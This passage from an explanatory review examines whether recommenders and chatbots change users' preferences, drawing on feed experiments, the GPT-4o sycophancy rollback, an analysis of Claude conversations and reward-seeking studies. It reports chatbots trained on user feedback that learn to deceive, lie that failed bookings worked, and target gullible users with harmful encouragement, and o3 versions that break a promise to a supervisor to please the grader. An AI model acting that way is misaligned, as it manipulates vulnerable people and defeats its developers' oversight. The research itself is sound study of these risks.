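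One proposal is to align each AI system with standards that suit its social role, and to have everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. For a system with a narrow purpose, the standards would come from its task or context. For a general-purpose assistant, they would come from an ideal of what a good assistant does.

This approach can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's even if their ratings and meta-preferences match. A fitness coach's job includes encouraging a reluctant client, within limits, but a news service's job does not include drawing readers into conspiracy theories. Human professions already make such distinctions. For example, a therapist may challenge a patient's wishes but should not recruit the patient to a political party.

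People will disagree about the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer methods based on agreement to adding up everyone's preferences, partly because agreement lets different systems follow different standards. That works best where a role is well defined, but Alice's assistant is part dietitian, part companion and part waiter. A good dietitian and a good waiter would respond differently when she asks for a burger.

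Standards also depend on what people think, so widely used assistants could gradually change the standards people judge them by. But shifting a standard that many people have negotiated should be much harder for an agent than shifting the ratings of the one person it is talking to.

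## Evidence from deployed recommenders and language models

Any standard for acceptable changes of preference matters in practice only if AI systems change people's preferences. Researchers can test whether they do by comparing a system's users with similar people who used a different system or none. Researchers need further evidence to show that training rewarded the change or that the system acts in order to cause it.

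### Experiments on real feeds

The best evidence of effects on users comes from experiments that altered people's feeds and then asked them about politics. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed the latest posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active users in the United States to one of the two feeds and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks.

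For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that intercepts and reorders a user's X feed. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. After three days with normal feeds, some participants saw less hostile content for a week and others saw more.

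In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended this technique to Facebook, Reddit and X at once, for six months around the 2024 presidential election. They tested five rankings. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

In the results below, feelings towards a party are in degrees from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and s.d. means standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from one another.

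| Experiment | Participants | Effect on attitudes | No significant effect on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | Switching to the algorithmic feed made views on policy and current events 0.12 s.d. more conservative | Party allegiance and hostility between parties, well-being |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | Less hostile content made feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer, and more made them 2.5 degrees colder | Time on X, shares, likes |
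| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | The gap between feelings towards one's own party and the other shrank by 1.5 degrees | Well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side, views on partisan violence |

The effects are small. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that a change of about two degrees matches three years of growing hostility between American parties, but the effect of less hostile content could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4 degrees. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, only two of the five rankings had a statistically significant effect on polarization by themselves. One moved insulting and outraged posts down and constructive ones up, and the other only added news from credible outlets.

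The researchers chose the rankings in both of these experiments, so the results show that reordering a feed can change how people feel about the other party, but they do not show that the platforms' own algorithms make people hostile. Gauthier and colleagues tested a platform's own algorithm and found that it had no detectable effect on hostility between parties but moved opinions on particular issues to the right. Of the roughly 1,200 participants who had been using the chronological feed, 25% of those who had to switch to the algorithmic one thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. The change seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents.

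In earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, academics and the platforms' owner, Meta, tested a chronological feed, a feed without reshared posts and a feed with less from like-minded sources, and found no effects on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues likewise found no such effects when they switched X's algorithm *off* for people who were used to it.

They suggest that this happens because the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, whose posts they still see when the algorithm is off. Participants who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. In a smaller group whose feeds the researchers could examine, the chronological feeds of people who had switched contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not. In a 2018 experiment, people who left Facebook altogether became less polarized,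 which fits this explanation because they stopped seeing both the algorithmic feed and the accounts it had led them to follow.

If this is right, an experiment that only switches an algorithm off can miss an effect the algorithm has already had. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, such as wanting more control over what they see.

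### Opinions, clicks and lasting preferences

None of these experiments measured a lasting change in what people want. Warmth towards a party is a feeling, and views on the Trump investigations are largely beliefs and judgements. The policy priorities that Gauthier and colleagues asked about come closest to preferences. Participants who switched to the algorithmic feed gave more weight to inflation, immigration and crime. But someone who has read a lot about crime may rank it higher because she now thinks there is more of it, even if what she wants has not changed.

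The experiments also provide little evidence about how long the effects last. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, seeing more or less hostile content changed participants' anger and sadness by about 4 or 5 points out of 100 while they were scrolling, but this effect was gone by the final survey, the day after the experiment ended. Stray and colleagues took their measurements while the new rankings were still running. They argue that a platform could sustain the effect by keeping such a ranking in place, which is different from a change that would persist without it.

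The accounts people follow are more durable but hard to interpret. Participants may have acquired a taste for conservative activists, or the algorithm may have introduced them to accounts they would always have liked.

A feed's ranking can affect whether people engage with a post without affecting their opinion of it. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes an experiment in which 585 people looked at versions of a Reddit feed that showed the same post in different positions. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place lowered the odds of engagement by about 40% but did not change how relevant, trustworthy or good people thought the post was.

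### Whether changed opinions earn more clicks

Russell's argument applies to a real platform only if the recommender changes its users and gets more clicks because they have changed. The simulated recommenders in earlier sections gained clicks this way, but only because the experimenters wrote rules that made it happen.

In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching users to X's algorithmic feed raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and changed their opinions. However, posts in that feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. People may have used X more just because the posts were more appealing, in which case the platform gained nothing from changing their opinions. It is also unclear how far the results reflect a reward for engagement, because Gauthier and colleagues note that the results depend on the preferences of the platform's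 owner.

The other two experiments offer little sign that changing people's opinions increases their engagement with a platform. When Piccardi and colleagues showed people more hostile content, they felt less warmly towards the other party, but the researchers detected no increase in the time they spent on X or the number of posts they shared and liked. Hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts. Political posts as a whole got more than non-political posts, so the researchers think that ranking by engagement probably promotes hostile content, which would be a side effect of promoting politics. But a week may be too short to detect a gain, since Russell's imaginary recommender loses clicks for the first month.

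Stray and colleagues found that their rankings reduced use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes. So at least on X, a platform could make its users slightly less polarized without reducing the time they spend there. These figures have the same ambiguity, because the rankings changed which posts users saw as well as the users themselves.

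A cleaner test would compare two recommenders trained on the same platform, one in the usual way and one with an objective that ignores gains from changing users' opinions. If the first changed its users' opinions more, the difference would be due to the objective. Such a test would need the platform's cooperation, and Carroll and colleagues point out that owners rarely let outsiders study the effects of a deployed recommender because the findings could damage their reputation.

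### Training chatbots on simulated users

Researchers can train a small language model without a platform's permission, so they can set the reward themselves and see what the model learns. Williams, Carroll and colleagues did this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate its users and rate its replies. In each round, they trained the chatbot to give more replies like those rated thumbs-up and fewer like those rated thumbs-down. Within a few rounds, it behaved harmfully in all four situations they tried.

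| The simulated user has | The chatbot learned to | What this changes in the user |
|---|---|---|
| A strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encourage it | Perhaps nothing, as the wish was already there |
| A ticket to book, but the booking system fails | Say the booking worked, or cast doubt on the trip | A belief or a plan |
| Doubts about whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks | A decision |
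| A political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme it is | Perhaps nothing |

In two of these situations, the chatbot earned its ratings mainly by endorsing what the user already wanted or thought. The situation with undecided users comes closest to a change of preference, because the chatbot gained by getting them to choose the harmful option. But the researchers had arranged for that choice to turn out well, so that users would be in a better mood when they rated the rest of the conversation. They concede that this is unrealistic.

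Their most worrying result came from therapy-like conversations in which most of the simulated users were independent-minded and a few were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Only these few rated harmful encouragement highly. Even when these users were just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else sound advice.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing standard safety data into the training, but even making it 75% of the total did little to reduce the harm. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them, which helped in some situations. When bookings failed, the veto stopped the chatbot from lying that they had worked, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

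The harmful chatbots often scored no worse than the original on common tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the tests showed no difference. The chatbots given extra safety data scored better on some tests but were still harmful to vulnerable users.

None of this required planning far ahead, because the conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not make the chatbots much more harmful.

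Simulated users react as a language model expects gullible people to react, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour, or whether they would want different things afterwards. It does show that an ordinary training method will produce the behaviour if a few users reward it. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study with real people by Wen and colleagues, which concerns what people believe about an answer rather than what they want. In that study, training on evaluators' feedback made models better at convincing them that wrong answers were right.

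### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. It began to reverse the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and so probably made the problem worse.

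Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it despite the testers' concerns. The trial was poorly suited to detecting a fault that users enjoy, because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that it had just added to the training. The trial also let OpenAI select the version that pleased users more, much like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

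This is good evidence that the training of a widely used system rewarded telling people what they wanted to hear. It is weaker than a controlled experiment because OpenAI had changed several things at once, and OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. The episode isn't evidence that anyone's preferences changed, since OpenAI reported no measurements of what users wanted before and after, and someone who enjoys praise can give it a thumbs-up without her preferences changing.

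In its earlier statement *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. As with clickbait, optimizing over a longer period should discourage flattery that people later tire of, but it could also let a chatbot gain by changing what satisfies them.

### What happens in real conversations

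Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. An automated system rated each conversation for its *potential* to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe problem was a potential to distort beliefs, found in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Such problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle or health.

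In some of these conversations, the chatbot confirmed users' elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it declared someone in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote romantic messages word for word and told the user when to send them.

Some transcripts contained signs of actual change, not just the potential for distortion. Some users adopted conspiracy theories that the chatbot had endorsed, and acted on them. Others sent messages that the chatbot had written and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Their regret suggests that they had acted against their values, and that the values themselves had not changed. Sharma and colleagues had no comparison group and could see only single conversations, so they can't tell whether a user would have come to believe a conspiracy theory anyway, or still believed it a month later.

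Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion. In a separate test on made-up prompts, a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the more distorting reply. A developer who trained on either the user ratings or that model's preferences might therefore unintentionally reward distortion.

The ratings don't prove that people liked being influenced. Someone who asks for help with a break-up may rate any sympathetic reply more generously than someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet. Some people may also want to leave such decisions to a chatbot, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't know whether the cause was a change in the chatbot or in who was giving feedback.

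### Acting for the sake of the reward

There is much less evidence about whether any system influences people on purpose. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated users, and it treated two otherwise identical users differently if one seemed gullible. A chatbot seeking high ratings would do this, but so would one that had merely learned a habit of encouraging people whose profiles contained certain cues.

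Williams and colleagues also let the chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it was willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. The researchers don't treat this as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested a model's aims without relying on its own account of them. They changed what the model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. Telling the model what the grader rewards would be less reliable, because the model may recognize the test. In one case, a model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward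 that.

Instead, they trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one thing and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two. (If the documents had described only the grader, a model might have followed its preference on the assumption that users shared it.) For a behaviour f, the measure is

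R(grader wants f, other party doesn't) − R(other party wants f, grader doesn't),

where R is how often the model does f. A positive number means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. In coding tasks, the conflicts were over trivial matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the results changed comparatively little between versions.

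A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it complete its task. How often it broke the promise depended on what it had come to believe:

| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
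| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Other models sided more with the grader after training that rewarded cheating on coding tests. On one question of coding style, the average difference in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in another.

These results are fairly strong evidence that training can make a model pursue what it believes is rewarded, even against its developers' wishes. But the o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The "users" in the documents were programmers in general, not the person giving the model its task. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend.

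In these tests the grader's preferences were fixed, so the model could satisfy them but not change them. A model's siding with its grader therefore doesn't show that it is trying to change what anyone wants. If the grader were a person, a model that cared about her ratings would have a reason to flatter or persuade her whenever it expected this to raise them. To test for this with the same method, researchers could teach one copy of a model that users give higher ratings after changing their minds, teach another copy that they don't, and see whether the first tries harder to change people's minds.
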